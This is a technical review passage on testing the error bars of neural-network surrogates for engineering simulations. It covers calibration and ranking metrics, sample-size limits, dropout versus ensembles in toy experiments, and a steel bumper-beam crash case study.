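In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) advises validating a surrogate on runs that were not used to develop it. Held-out runs used to choose the dropout rate or the stopping point count as development runs, so the final check needs a fresh set. The stopping point matters because, as NVIDIA warns, the size and the ranking of the error bars can be at their best at different stages of training, and both can get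 worse while the training loss still improves.

The held-out inputs should also be a random sample of the cases the surrogate will be used on, because the results may not hold for other cases. For each held-out run, the dropout passes give a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ at every output point $k$, and the solver gives the reference value $y_k$. All the metrics below are computed from these three values.

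### The size of the error bars

The standardized residual is the error measured in units of the error bar:

$$z_k = \frac{y_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the bumper example, where the prediction fell 15 mm short, $z$ is about 5. If the error bars are calibrated and the errors are Gaussian, the residuals scatter like draws from a standard normal distribution. Their root mean square, or z-RMS, is then close to 1:

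$$\text{z-RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} z_k^2}$$

A z-RMS of 3 means the error bars are about three times too narrow, and a value below 1 means they are too wide.

Coverage is the share of solver values that fall inside the stated interval. For a 95% interval under a Gaussian assumption,

$$\text{coverage}_{95} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|z_k|\le 1.96\,\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage counts every point outside the interval once, however far outside it lies. Suppose 95 of 100 points have $z = 0.5$ and the other five have $z = 20$. Coverage is exactly 95%, but the z-RMS is 4.5. An interval can also have the right coverage at 95% and the wrong coverage at 50%, so Anderson and colleagues compute it at every level from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. They then add up the squared gaps between stated and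 observed coverage to get one calibration error.

A model can reach any coverage target by making its intervals enormous. Sharpness, the mean of the $\sigma_k$, exposes this. Of two equally calibrated surrogates, the one with the smaller sharpness value is more useful, because its intervals rule out more. The negative log predictive density (NLPD) scores the mean and the error bar together:

$$\text{NLPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_k^2)+\frac{z_k^2}{2}\right]$$

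A lower score is better. The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the error bar. On average, the true distribution of the data gets the best possible score. The squared residual makes the score sensitive to a few overconfident points, since a single $z$ of 20 adds 200 to the sum.

The number of dropout passes also affects these metrics. With few passes, some $\sigma_k$ come out much too small by chance, which makes their standardized residuals huge. Even if the errors had exactly the Gaussian spread that dropout implies, the z-RMS would be about 1.08 with 20 passes and about 1.55 with five.

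### The order of the error bars

Error ranking concerns whether the large error bars fall on the large errors. The rank correlation, also called Spearman's, replaces each absolute error and each $\sigma_k$ by its position in sorted order and correlates the positions. Without ties, and with $d_k$ as the difference between the two positions of point $k$,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

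A value of 1 means the uncertainty sorts the points exactly as the error does, and 0 means no relation.

A sparsification curve shows what the ranking is worth to someone who discards the least trusted predictions. The user removes the fraction $f$ of predictions with the largest $\sigma_k$ and computes the mean absolute error (MAE) of the rest. If the ranking is good, the curve falls as $f$ grows. Sorting by the true errors gives the lowest possible curve, called the oracle. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, define the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE, as the normalised area between the two curves:

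$$\text{AUSE} = \frac{1}{\text{MAE}(S)}\int_0^1 \Big[\text{MAE}\big(S_U(f)\big)-\text{MAE}\big(S_E(f)\big)\Big]\,df$$

Here $S$ is the whole test set, $S_U(f)$ is what remains after removing the most uncertain fraction $f$, and $S_E(f)$ is what remains after removing the fraction $f$ with the largest errors. A value of zero means the ranking by uncertainty matches the ranking by error.

Even ideal error bars rarely reach an AUSE of zero, because an error bar gives the range of likely errors and the actual error may fall anywhere in that range. When Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues scored the true noise distribution of their artificial data, the AUSE was 0.59 for constant noise and 0.23 for noise that varied with the input. AUSE also has no fixed upper limit, so it is suitable for comparing two surrogates on the same held-out runs but not for certifying one surrogate alone.

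AUSE takes the size of the errors into account, and rank correlation does not. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) gives this as AUSE's advantage, since misplacing a large error raises AUSE more. With errors of 1, 2, 3 and 40, for example, swapping the two smallest in the ranking and swapping the two largest both give a rank correlation of 0.8. The AUSE is 0.02 for the first swap and 0.27 for the second, which discards the error of 3 before the error of 40. The advantage depends on having a few very large errors. With errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, swapping the two smallest raises AUSE more than swapping the two largest.

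Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using rank correlation because in their tests it fell to about zero on large test sets, even for the true distribution. This looks like a calculation error. In one of their data sets, the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $|\cos(1.5\pi x)|$. The rank correlation between this standard deviation and the absolute errors should be about 0.5, but they report 0.03.

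AUROC applies when the user has sorted the cases into two groups, such as predictions outside and inside tolerance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case $i$ has a higher uncertainty $u$ than a randomly chosen good case $j$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_b\,n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{bad}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{good}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[u_i=u_j]\Big)$$

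Here $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of bad and good cases. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Many studies instead compute AUROC for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. That is a different test, because a surrogate may predict an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly.

### Four predictions, three sets of error bars

Suppose a surrogate makes four predictions with absolute errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm, and errors above 2.5 mm count as bad. The table shows scores for three possible sets of standard deviations for these predictions.

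| Metric | 2.5 for every prediction | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-RMS | 1.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Coverage at 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| NLPD | 2.44 | 49.4 | 2.21 |
| Sharpness | 2.5 mm | 0.25 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| AUSE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, bad against good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The constant error bar looks nearly calibrated, but it is equally wide for the error of 4 mm and the error of 1 mm. Discarding predictions by this uncertainty is the same as discarding them at random. Anderson and colleagues similarly observe that using the overall distribution of their fusion surrogate's errors as the error bar of every prediction gives a perfect calibration score but no predictive capability.

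The standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 are ten times too small, but they rank the errors perfectly. Multiplying them by ten gives the last column, which matches or beats the constant error bar on every metric. Rescaling the constant error bar cannot improve its ranking.

To flag unreliable predictions, the uncertainties mainly need to rank predictions by error, because if they are all ten times too small, a threshold ten times smaller flags the same predictions. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) makes the same distinction for classifiers, where rescaling a network's probabilities changes its calibration error but not the order of the inputs, and a good order shows where the model is safe to use. Calibration matters when the number itself enters a decision. An engineer who sets the threshold at 5 mm because the design has 10 mm to spare,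 or who adds two standard deviations to a predicted temperature before comparing it with a limit, needs error bars of the right size.

The ranking also has to cover the items being flagged, whether those are points or whole cases. NVIDIA's rank correlation ranks the points within each geometry and then averages over geometries, so a high value means the error bars show where in a prediction the errors are largest. A flag that sends whole cases back to the solver has to rank cases instead. A crash surrogate could correctly put its widest error bars on the folding part of the beam in every run, yet have the same average uncertainty for its best and worst runs. If a surrogate overestimates a car's drag by the same amount in every case, no uncertainty estimate can rank the cases by error, because the errors are all equal.

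### Error bars under distribution shift

Scores on familiar inputs can hide a failure on unfamiliar ones. The growth ratio measures whether the uncertainty keeps pace with the error when the inputs change:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

The growth ratio is the growth in $\sigma$, the typical uncertainty over a group of cases, divided by the growth in the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Suppose a surrogate's error grows fivefold on a new body style while its dropout standard deviation doubles. The growth ratio is 0.4, and error bars that fitted the old body style are 2.5 times too narrow for the new one. Rescaling all the error bars by one factor cannot fix this, because the factor cancels in the ratio. A surrogate with a growth ratio well below 1 could still separate new cases from familiar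 ones with an AUROC of 1, since a doubled uncertainty may be enough to tell them apart.

### Five runs are five tests

Chavare's five held-out crash simulations give about seven million comparisons between surrogate and solver, one for each mesh point at each saved moment. Neighbouring points move together, however, and so do their errors. *M-CaStLe* (2026), a paper on data from grids in space and time, gives a formula for the number of independent samples to which $N$ correlated ones are equivalent:

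$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\rho_k\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart. If $\rho_k = 0.9^k$, a line of 1,000 points is equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Often the correlation does not decay to zero. For example, a surrogate that misjudges the overall stiffness of a beam is wrong everywhere in that run. With a constant correlation of 0.5, a million points are equivalent to about two independent ones.

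The correlation between mesh points matters most for judging how precise a coverage figure is. With $N$ independent tests and a coverage of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. *Simulation-Based Inference with Quantile Regression* (2024) uses this formula to show that 1,000 simulations estimate coverage to within 1.6 percentage points. At 95% coverage, 20 independent tests leave a standard error of about five points. Putting seven million mesh points into the formula gives far too small an error, because the formula assumes they are independent. A better procedure computes the coverage for each run and measures how much it varies between runs. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that AUSE, NLPD and calibration error all stabilized only beyond about 1,000 test samples, even though those samples were independent.

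The same problem affects claims about misses, the bad predictions that go unflagged. If a share $p$ of all cases are misses, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A surrogate with no misses in five held-out runs could still have a miss rate as high as 45%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 14% after 20 runs without a miss and to just below 5% after 59.

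Since the late 1980s, the nuclear industry has used a method the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 to decide how many runs of an accident code a safety case needs. As Mendizábal Sanz explains, if the largest of 59 randomly sampled results lies below a safety limit, the probability of exceeding that limit is under 5%, with 95% confidence. The required number rises to 93 if one result exceeds the limit and to 124 if two do. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The industry applies it to the code's outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for a surrogate's errors.

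Wilks' rule requires independent random runs, which engineers do not always use. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) used 59 runs for each of three configurations of a reactor's emergency cooling, but drew them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly over their ranges. Mendizábal Sanz warns against using Wilks' rule with Latin hypercube sampling, because Wilks' proof assumes simple random sampling. Surrogate developers often spread their solver runs evenly too, and a held-out set taken from those runs also violates this assumption.

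The rule also tends to overestimate the error itself. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) applied it to a normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The 59-run limit was 2.31, or 41% too high. An engineer who used the largest of 59 surrogate errors as a safety margin would usually add more margin than necessary.

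Fifty-nine runs without a miss, meaning a bad prediction that the flag failed to catch, put an upper limit on the share of all cases that are misses. They do not show that the flag works, because if the surrogate is rarely wrong, a flag that never fires would also pass. Measuring the share of bad predictions that the flag catches requires testing it on bad predictions. At the 3.8% failure rate of Jeong and colleagues' reactor surrogate, collecting 59 failures would take roughly 1,550 held-out runs. Adding difficult cases to the test set supplies failures faster, but the result no longer describes ordinary use.

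### The solver's own errors

The formulas so far take the solver's output as exact. A particle simulation adds sampling noise with some standard deviation $s_k$, and the residual should allow for it:

$$z_k = \frac{y_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+s_k^2}}$$

Suppose the surrogate's error bar is a correct 1% of the dose and the simulation's noise is 2%. Without the correction, the z-RMS is 2.2, so the surrogate looks overconfident by more than a factor of two. The noise also makes the ranking less reliable, since part of each apparent error is random. Simulating more protons for the held-out runs reduces both problems.

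Numerical error is harder to detect. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) lists limited spatial resolution, truncation and rounding as sources of error in scientific simulations, and notes that simulations often amplify small numerical errors. A surrogate trained and tested on data from the same coarse mesh reproduces the mesh error, so the test doesn't reveal it. Repeating a few held-out runs on a finer mesh shows roughly how large the mesh error is. If refining the mesh moves the intrusion by 4 mm, a surrogate error bar of 2 mm understates the distance to the exact solution of the equations.

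Engineers sometimes allow for such an error by tightening the limit. Yu and colleagues used a fuel-cladding temperature limit of 600 °C for their reactor cases, instead of the usual 1,200 °C for this type of accident, because their code divides the core too coarsely to resolve local hot spots. A surrogate of that code would miss the same hot spots, and its dropout variance would not reveal them.

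Even an exact solution of the equations can differ from reality. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true value as the code's output plus a bias $D$, and the code's output as the surrogate's output $M^*$ plus a second bias $D^*$. Together,

$$y_{\text{true}}(x) = M^*(x) + D^*(x) + D(x)$$

Held-out runs measure $D^*$, the surrogate's error relative to the solver, but measuring $D$ requires experiments. If a crash code is wrong by 10 mm for some new alloy, a surrogate that matches the code to within 1 mm is also wrong by about 10 mm, though it may still be perfectly calibrated against the code.

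Mendizábal Sanz's acceptance criterion for surrogates leaves out $D^*$ because he assumes developers have made it small. A surrogate takes so little compute that the analyst can run it until sampling uncertainty is negligible, and the criterion then only compares one percentile with the limit. A million surrogate runs would give a very precise percentile of a model that may be wrong. Mendizábal Sanz uses surrogates only to estimate how uncertain inputs spread the results, and uses the original code for the predictions.

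### Average error and the quantity that decides

A surrogate's average error over the whole field may be a poor guide to its error in the quantity an engineer needs, such as the largest intrusion in a crash or the peak temperature in a reactor. If a bumper surrogate is exact except at 50 of its 13,882 mesh points, possibly those nearest the occupants, where it is off by 30 mm, its mean absolute error is 0.11 mm. Coverage over the field would be 99.6% even if all 50 points fell outside their intervals.

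Errors of this kind are common because networks learn smooth, large-scale patterns first and fine detail much later. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) demonstrates this with a network trained on a sum of four waves of equal height. The shortest wave, with 15 cycles, took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the longest, with one. Sharp fronts and thin boundary layers consist of such fine detail, and they control heat fluxes, stresses and energy dissipation.

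These quantities depend on gradients, which magnify fine-scale errors. If the solver returns $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the surrogate returns the same curve plus a ripple, $0.01\sin(100\pi x)$, the error in the field is 1%. The error in the gradient is 50%, because the slope of the ripple has amplitude $\pi$ and the slope of the solver's curve has amplitude $2\pi$. Duraisamy therefore calls for reporting errors in fluxes and dissipation, and errors at separate length scales, alongside the error averaged over the field.

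The interval on a decision quantity also needs care. Many such quantities are weighted sums of field values, $Q = \sum_i a_i f_i$, as when drag adds up the pressure over a car's surface. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q] = \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}a_i a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}[f_i,f_j]$$

Adding up the pointwise variances as if the points were independent keeps the first sum and drops the second. For an average over 100 points, each with a standard deviation of 2 mm, this gives a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the correct value is 2 mm. NVIDIA describes the independent sum as a lower bound on the interval for a quantity such as drag. This assumes that correlated errors add up in the weighted sum rather than cancel. For a difference between two points, such as how much closer the bumper has moved to the cabin, shared errors cancel, so the independent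 sum gives an interval that is too wide.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with X-ray images of a fusion capsule. In a trial without dropout, they used the surrogate's past errors as the uncertainty and drew sample images in two ways. When they added the errors to each pixel separately, the noise averaged out, and the contour at 17% of peak brightness, which describes the capsule's shape, hardly changed between samples. When they instead varied the 32 numbers from which the surrogate builds the whole image, the contour moved, consistent with how the simulated shape responds to disturbances.

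Monte Carlo dropout can avoid the independence assumption. The user computes $Q$ from the complete field of each pass and takes the standard deviation of the $T$ values, so the error bar includes any correlation between points within a pass. Each pass must use one mask for the whole field. Standard dropout layers draw a separate mask for every entry in a batch, so a surrogate that processes mesh points as separate entries gives neighbouring points different masks in the same pass. The sampled fields then contain point-to-point noise, which mostly cancels in an average over many points and leaves an error bar close to zero.

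## Experiments where the true answer is known exactly

A researcher who tests a network on a made-up function can compute the network's error at every input, including inputs far from all the training data. The researcher also sets the noise and chooses which inputs the training data cover, so the experiment can isolate one mechanism. For example, if an error bar fails to widen in a gap in the training data, the cause can't be a coarse mesh or a missing input variable.

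### A gap in one dimension

Djupskås and colleagues, whose preprint dates from December 2025, built their test functions from a sine wave and a random parabola:

$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1 x + \left(r_2 + \tfrac12\right)x^2$$

They drew $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ from a standard normal distribution. They trained the networks on 15, 50 or 150 points between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The sine wave rises from trough to crest entirely within the gap. A network that joined the two sides with a straight line would miss the sine part by up to 0.39, about eight times the smaller noise level.

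The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. Djupskås and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. They sampled the Bayesian network's weights with an algorithm that converges to the exact posterior.

All three methods predicted the function better with more data, even inside the gap. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the outermost training points. The dropout interval kept nearly the same width across the whole range, and in some cases it was narrower where there were no data. More noise widened the dropout interval but left its width just as uniform. This is expected from Foong and colleagues' work on gaps.

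The Gaussian process widens because of how it computes its variance:

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top\big(K+\sigma_n^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the variance at $x$ before any data, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the vector of covariances between $x$ and each training input, $K$ is the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. Far from the data, the entries of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ approach zero, so the variance approaches $k(x,x)$.

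### A hole in two dimensions

The target in the two-dimensional test was a smooth surface with rapid ripples at its centre and a ring of small bumps. All the training points lay outside a circle that contained the ripples. The dropout network, now with 124 units in each hidden layer, trained on 10,000 points, and the Gaussian process on 500. Djupskås and colleagues chose these numbers so that both methods fitted the training data about equally well.

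The Gaussian process's variance was small where it had data and larger in the hole. The dropout variance was the same everywhere, although the network's errors in the hole were large. The errors themselves don't count against dropout, because no method could have predicted ripples that the data did not contain. But a flag based on the dropout variance could not have distinguished predictions inside the hole from those outside it.

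The Gaussian process may also have been overconfident in the hole, because it learned from the smoother surrounding region how fast the surface varies. Djupskås and colleagues give no coverage figures that would settle this. Overconfidence matters less for flagging unreliable predictions, which only requires uncertainty to be higher in the hole than elsewhere.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a large surrogate. A surrogate trained on thousands of solver runs may have many inputs, a different architecture and dropout in only a few layers, and its new cases rarely all fall in a single well-defined gap in the training data. Its dropout variance can also differ between inputs for reasons unrelated to gaps, and those differences may still happen to rank the errors well. Small experiments cannot rule that out, but they do show that dropout training by itself does not make the error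 bar widen where data are missing, even when the network is big enough for the problem. Pim and Pryer's one-dimensional dose benchmark is closer to real use.

### Combining networks from different random starts

A neural network's predictions also depend on the seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights. Djupskås and colleagues trained their one-dimensional dropout network with 100 seeds. The mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156 between seeds. Noise accounts for at most a few hundredths of that average, so nearly all of it is misfit. Four seeds listed separately had errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but in repeated runs the variance behaved the same way for every seed, so someone with a single network could not tell from its error bars whether it was one of the more accurate ones.

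When they pooled the predictions of several seeds, the error bar did widen in the gap and outside the data, and looked much more like that of the two Bayesian methods. The variance of $M$ pooled networks shows why. With $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ as the dropout mean and variance of network $m$, and $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

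The first term of the pooled variance is the dropout variance, which is the same everywhere. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which is most where there are no data to constrain them. Suppose every network has a dropout standard deviation of 0.10 everywhere, and the networks' means have a standard deviation of 0.02 near the data and 0.40 in the gap. The pooled standard deviation is then 0.10 near the data and 0.41 in the gap.

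All the widening comes from the second term, which a deep ensemble without dropout also has. When Djupskås and colleagues removed dropout, the pooled error bar came closer to the Bayesian ones, which supports this reading. Pooling also loses the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, because ten seeds need ten training runs.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a statistical reason why seeds carry so much information. It splits epistemic uncertainty into a part from the random choice of training data and a part from the randomness of training. In its experiments, the part from training randomness, which an ensemble captures, appeared to be larger.

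Pooling several networks cannot reveal an error that they all make. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with almost no noise. Where the ensemble's mean prediction was systematically wrong, disagreement between the networks stayed low, and the error appeared in the ensemble's noise estimate instead. *Position* also identifies dropout as a source of such bias, because it constrains the fit by design.

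### Output size and learned dropout rates

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) tested whether their one-layer calculation also holds for a deeper, non-linear network. They trained a network with one input and one output on 32,000 points from several noise-free functions. With so many exact points and no gaps between them, the correct error bar is close to zero everywhere. The dropout error bar rose and fell with the value of the function and differed between dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. On noisy data around a constant, it was flat and grew with the dropout rate.

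For the functions shown in their paper, Verdoja and Kyrki removed the constant term from the output layer, so the whole output passed through units that dropout could switch off. Most surrogates keep that term, which probably weakens the effect. Verdoja and Kyrki's calculation also implies that noise in the data hardly matters, but Djupskås and colleagues saw the dropout variance grow with noise. Sample size probably explains the difference. A network with more than 1,100 weights can fit the noise in 50 points by using larger weights, but not the noise in 32,000.

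Caldeira and Nord chose a physical system with a textbook formula for *Deeply Uncertain*. A pendulum of length $L$ and period $T$ gives the gravitational acceleration as

$$g = \frac{4\pi^2 L}{T^2}$$

Caldeira and Nord compared concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rates, with a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, using ten samples from each. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and predicted $g$ from a pendulum's mass, swing angle, length and ten noisy measurements of its period. They were trained on 90,000 simulated examples.

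They trained on pendulum lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 m and tested on longer ones, keeping $g$ within its training range. Their miscalibration score is the area between the observed coverage curve and the ideal one. It is 0 for perfect coverage and 0.5 at worst.

| Pendulum length | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
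| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.067 |

Concrete dropout was the best calibrated of the three methods inside the training range and by far the worst outside it. It had learned dropout rates below 0.0001 in every layer. At a rate of 0.0001, ten passes through 300 hidden units drop no units for about three-quarters of the inputs, so the passes agree exactly and the dropout variance is zero. The good calibration inside the training range therefore comes almost entirely from an extra network output that estimates the noise in the data, which all three methods had.

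The other two methods also had limits. When $g$ itself exceeded the training maximum of 15 m/s², every network still predicted values near 15, and the epistemic uncertainty was far smaller than the error.

Because the noise was also known, Caldeira and Nord could check the noise estimates against standard error propagation. When the period noise in training ranged only from 1% to 5%, every method gave all inputs the same relative uncertainty. The correlation between concrete dropout's estimates and the correct values was 0.08, but it rose to 0.82 when the noise ranged up to 20%.

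### Simulated fields that favour dropout

*A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (Amouzou and Lee, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which dropout outperformed a Bayesian linear regression on the same inputs. The experiment used 100 random fields on a square, generated from a Gaussian process plus noise, with 20,000 training and 5,000 test points each. The networks had two hidden layers, and their inputs included 25, 135 or 250 basis functions, which are fixed spatial patterns whose weighted sum approximates the field.

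Amouzou and Lee searched over the dropout rate, the weight decay and the multiplier that turns a standard deviation into an interval. They scored each combination by the width of its intervals plus a penalty for values outside them. The best version combined dropout variance with a learned noise output. Its 95% intervals covered between 95% and 99% of the test values and were narrower than the baseline's in ten of twelve settings. In the roughest field with 25 basis functions, its intervals had an average width of 2.17 and coverage of 97.8%, compared with 3.05 and 94.9% for the baseline. Intervals from dropout variance alone were even narrower but covered too few of the test values.

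This is good evidence that a tuned dropout network can produce useful intervals near its training data. It is not evidence about regions without training data, because the test points were scattered among the training points. With about 20,000 random points on a unit square, the nearest one is typically about 0.004 away, while these fields stay correlated over distances of 0.3 or 0.6. The baseline could also be beaten, because the regression only approximated an exact Gaussian process with the true settings, which would on average score at least as well as any other method on these fields. The networks probably gained by combining the basis functions non-linearly, which would explain why they also had the smaller prediction error in eleven of the twelve settings.

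Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Partial Differential Equations with Jump Discontinuities in Coefficients*, report a second result in dropout's favour. They trained networks both to match data and to satisfy a differential equation whose coefficients jump. Since they knew the solutions, they could compare the true error with the dropout variance, and the two were broadly high in the same areas. The comparison is qualitative, and the overlap may arise because steep transitions are hard to fit and also tend to need large weights, which raise dropout variance whether or not data are scarce there.

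### Whether the dropout networks had a fair chance

Djupskås and colleagues chose their settings with Optuna, an automatic search tool, but do not report which score the search optimised. They used the same dropout rate and the same weight decay of 0.0001 for 15 data points and for 150, although the Bayesian derivation requires weight decay to fall as the data grow. Their comparison also mixes the difference in method with a difference in activation function, because the dropout network used ReLU units and the Bayesian network used smooth tanh units. They concede that rejecting Monte Carlo dropout outright would take further experiments. The abstract's wording on whether dropout's error bars are as reliable as Bayesian ones changed from "is not" in the preprint to "may not be" in the version published in January 2026.

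Better settings would certainly have changed the width of the error bars. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, found the error bars unstable under changes in the dropout rate, the length of training and the number of weights. Amouzou and Lee's search helped with the width, but it may have missed the best dropout rate, since nearly all of their best regions had rates of 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.10 was the lowest they tried.

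Better settings are less likely to have made the error bars widen in the gap. In the tutorial, dropout had trouble detecting unfamiliar inputs regardless of the instability. Djupskås and colleagues also varied the regularisation and gave the loss the true noise level, but the dropout variance still did not match the noise. Ordinary tuning scores settings on points from the same region as the training data, so it does not test the error bars in the gap. An engineer could withhold a whole region and tune on that, but a larger multiplier would widen the intervals near the data just as much as those in the gap.

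## Tests on held-out simulator runs in crash, fusion and reactor work

Most engineers who test a surrogate's error bars run the solver on new designs from the same range as the training designs and compare the results, rather than withholding part of that range from training. This test is easy, and error bars that fail it are unlikely to be reliable on unfamiliar designs. Published results vary widely. Nominal 95% dropout intervals covered 100% of the solver's values in a crash study and 0.3% in a first attempt on a particle accelerator.

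### A steel bumper beam

In July 2026 Chavare published a comparison of dropout with a deep ensemble on his bumper-beam simulations. He trained one network with concrete dropout and an ensemble of ten networks without dropout, each from a different random start. All eleven had the same architecture with 6.07 million weights and trained for the same number of passes through the same 85 OpenRadioss runs, in which the thickness of two steel parts varied. He checked the error bars at one mesh point on the front face of the beam, at the 101 saved times in each of the five held-out runs.

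The dropout band, two standard deviations either side of the mean of 50 passes, contained the solver's value at every moment of all five runs. It averaged 13.75 mm wide by Chavare's figures, and the network's mean error was 4.50%. The ensemble had a lower mean error, 2.89%, but its band averaged only 7.65 mm wide and contained 42.2% of the solver's values. Chavare concludes that only the dropout bands are trustworthy. They also needed one training run, while the ensemble needed ten.

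| Run | DP600 thickness (mm) | Dropout error | Dropout band (mm) | Ensemble error | Ensemble band (mm) | Ensemble coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.699 | 3.82% | 14.49 | 2.37% | 2.43 | 5% |
| 37 | 1.999 | 3.35% | 14.33 | 2.50% | 3.67 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.788 | 4.86% | 12.56 | 2.97% | 11.06 | 67% |
| 33 | 2.773 | 4.99% | 14.12 | 3.06% | 11.09 | 67% |
| 83 | 2.618 | 5.50% | 15.27 | 3.56% | 10.01 | 65% |

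The dropout bands in the table average 14.15 mm, slightly more than the stated 13.75 mm. The ensemble's 2.89% error is the average of its members' individual errors, and averaging the ten predictions before computing the error could only lower it.

The ensemble's low coverage comes from an error that its members share. Suppose each network's prediction equals the solver's value plus a shared bias $b$ plus an individual error with standard deviation $s$. The average of $M$ networks then has a mean squared error of

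$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\mu-y)^2\big] = b^2+\frac{s^2}{M}$$

Without a shared bias, the average of ten networks would typically miss the solver's value by about $0.3s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and a band of $\pm 2s$ would almost always contain it. In run 16 the band was 2.43 mm wide, so $s$ was about 0.6 mm, yet the solver's curve lay outside the band at 95% of the time points. The networks' predictions were much closer to each other than to the solver's values. Chavare's explanation is that with a flexible network and only two thicknesses to vary, nearly every training run reaches an equivalent solution.

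One badly trained network accounted for most of the width of the ensemble's band in the other three runs. Nine members had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, while the tenth had an error of 6.69%. Chavare kept it because occasional poor training is part of how ensembles work. If nine networks agree exactly and the tenth is $d$ away from them, the standard deviation is $0.3d$ and the band is $1.2d$ wide. One network 9 mm away from the others is therefore enough to produce an 11 mm band. An ensemble trained from ten other random starts might have had narrow bands in all five runs, and even lower coverage.

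### Are the dropout bands calibrated?

Chavare calls the dropout bands "conservative" and "well-calibrated". The 95% band covered all of the values, either because it is too wide or by chance, and five runs at one of the 13,882 mesh points are too few to tell which.

The width of the band also varies little with the size of the error. Across the five runs, the error varies by a factor of 1.6 and the band by a factor of 1.2. The rank correlation between them, computed from the table, is 0.2. For the ensemble it is 0.7, although five runs in random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chavare correctly points out that the widest dropout band belongs to the worst-predicted run. He also describes the run with the narrowest band as one of the better-predicted ones, but its error of 4.86% is above the average. With 50 passes, each band has a sampling error of up to about 10%, or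 1.4 mm, so a second set of random masks could change the order of the widths.

Within each run, the dropout band widens during the crash, which is consistent with the tendency of surrogates of this type to drift away from the solver late in a run. But the displacement also grows from zero to about 180 mm, and dropout variance tends to grow with the size of the output, so the band might well widen even if the error did not.

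The 14 mm dropout band is too wide to separate the best design from the worst by the peak displacement of this mesh point, although Chavare considers it tight enough for screening designs. By his own figures, the peak varies only from about 175 to 185 mm across the whole design space. A user who predicted 180 mm for every design, with a band of 7 mm either side, would also cover every peak.

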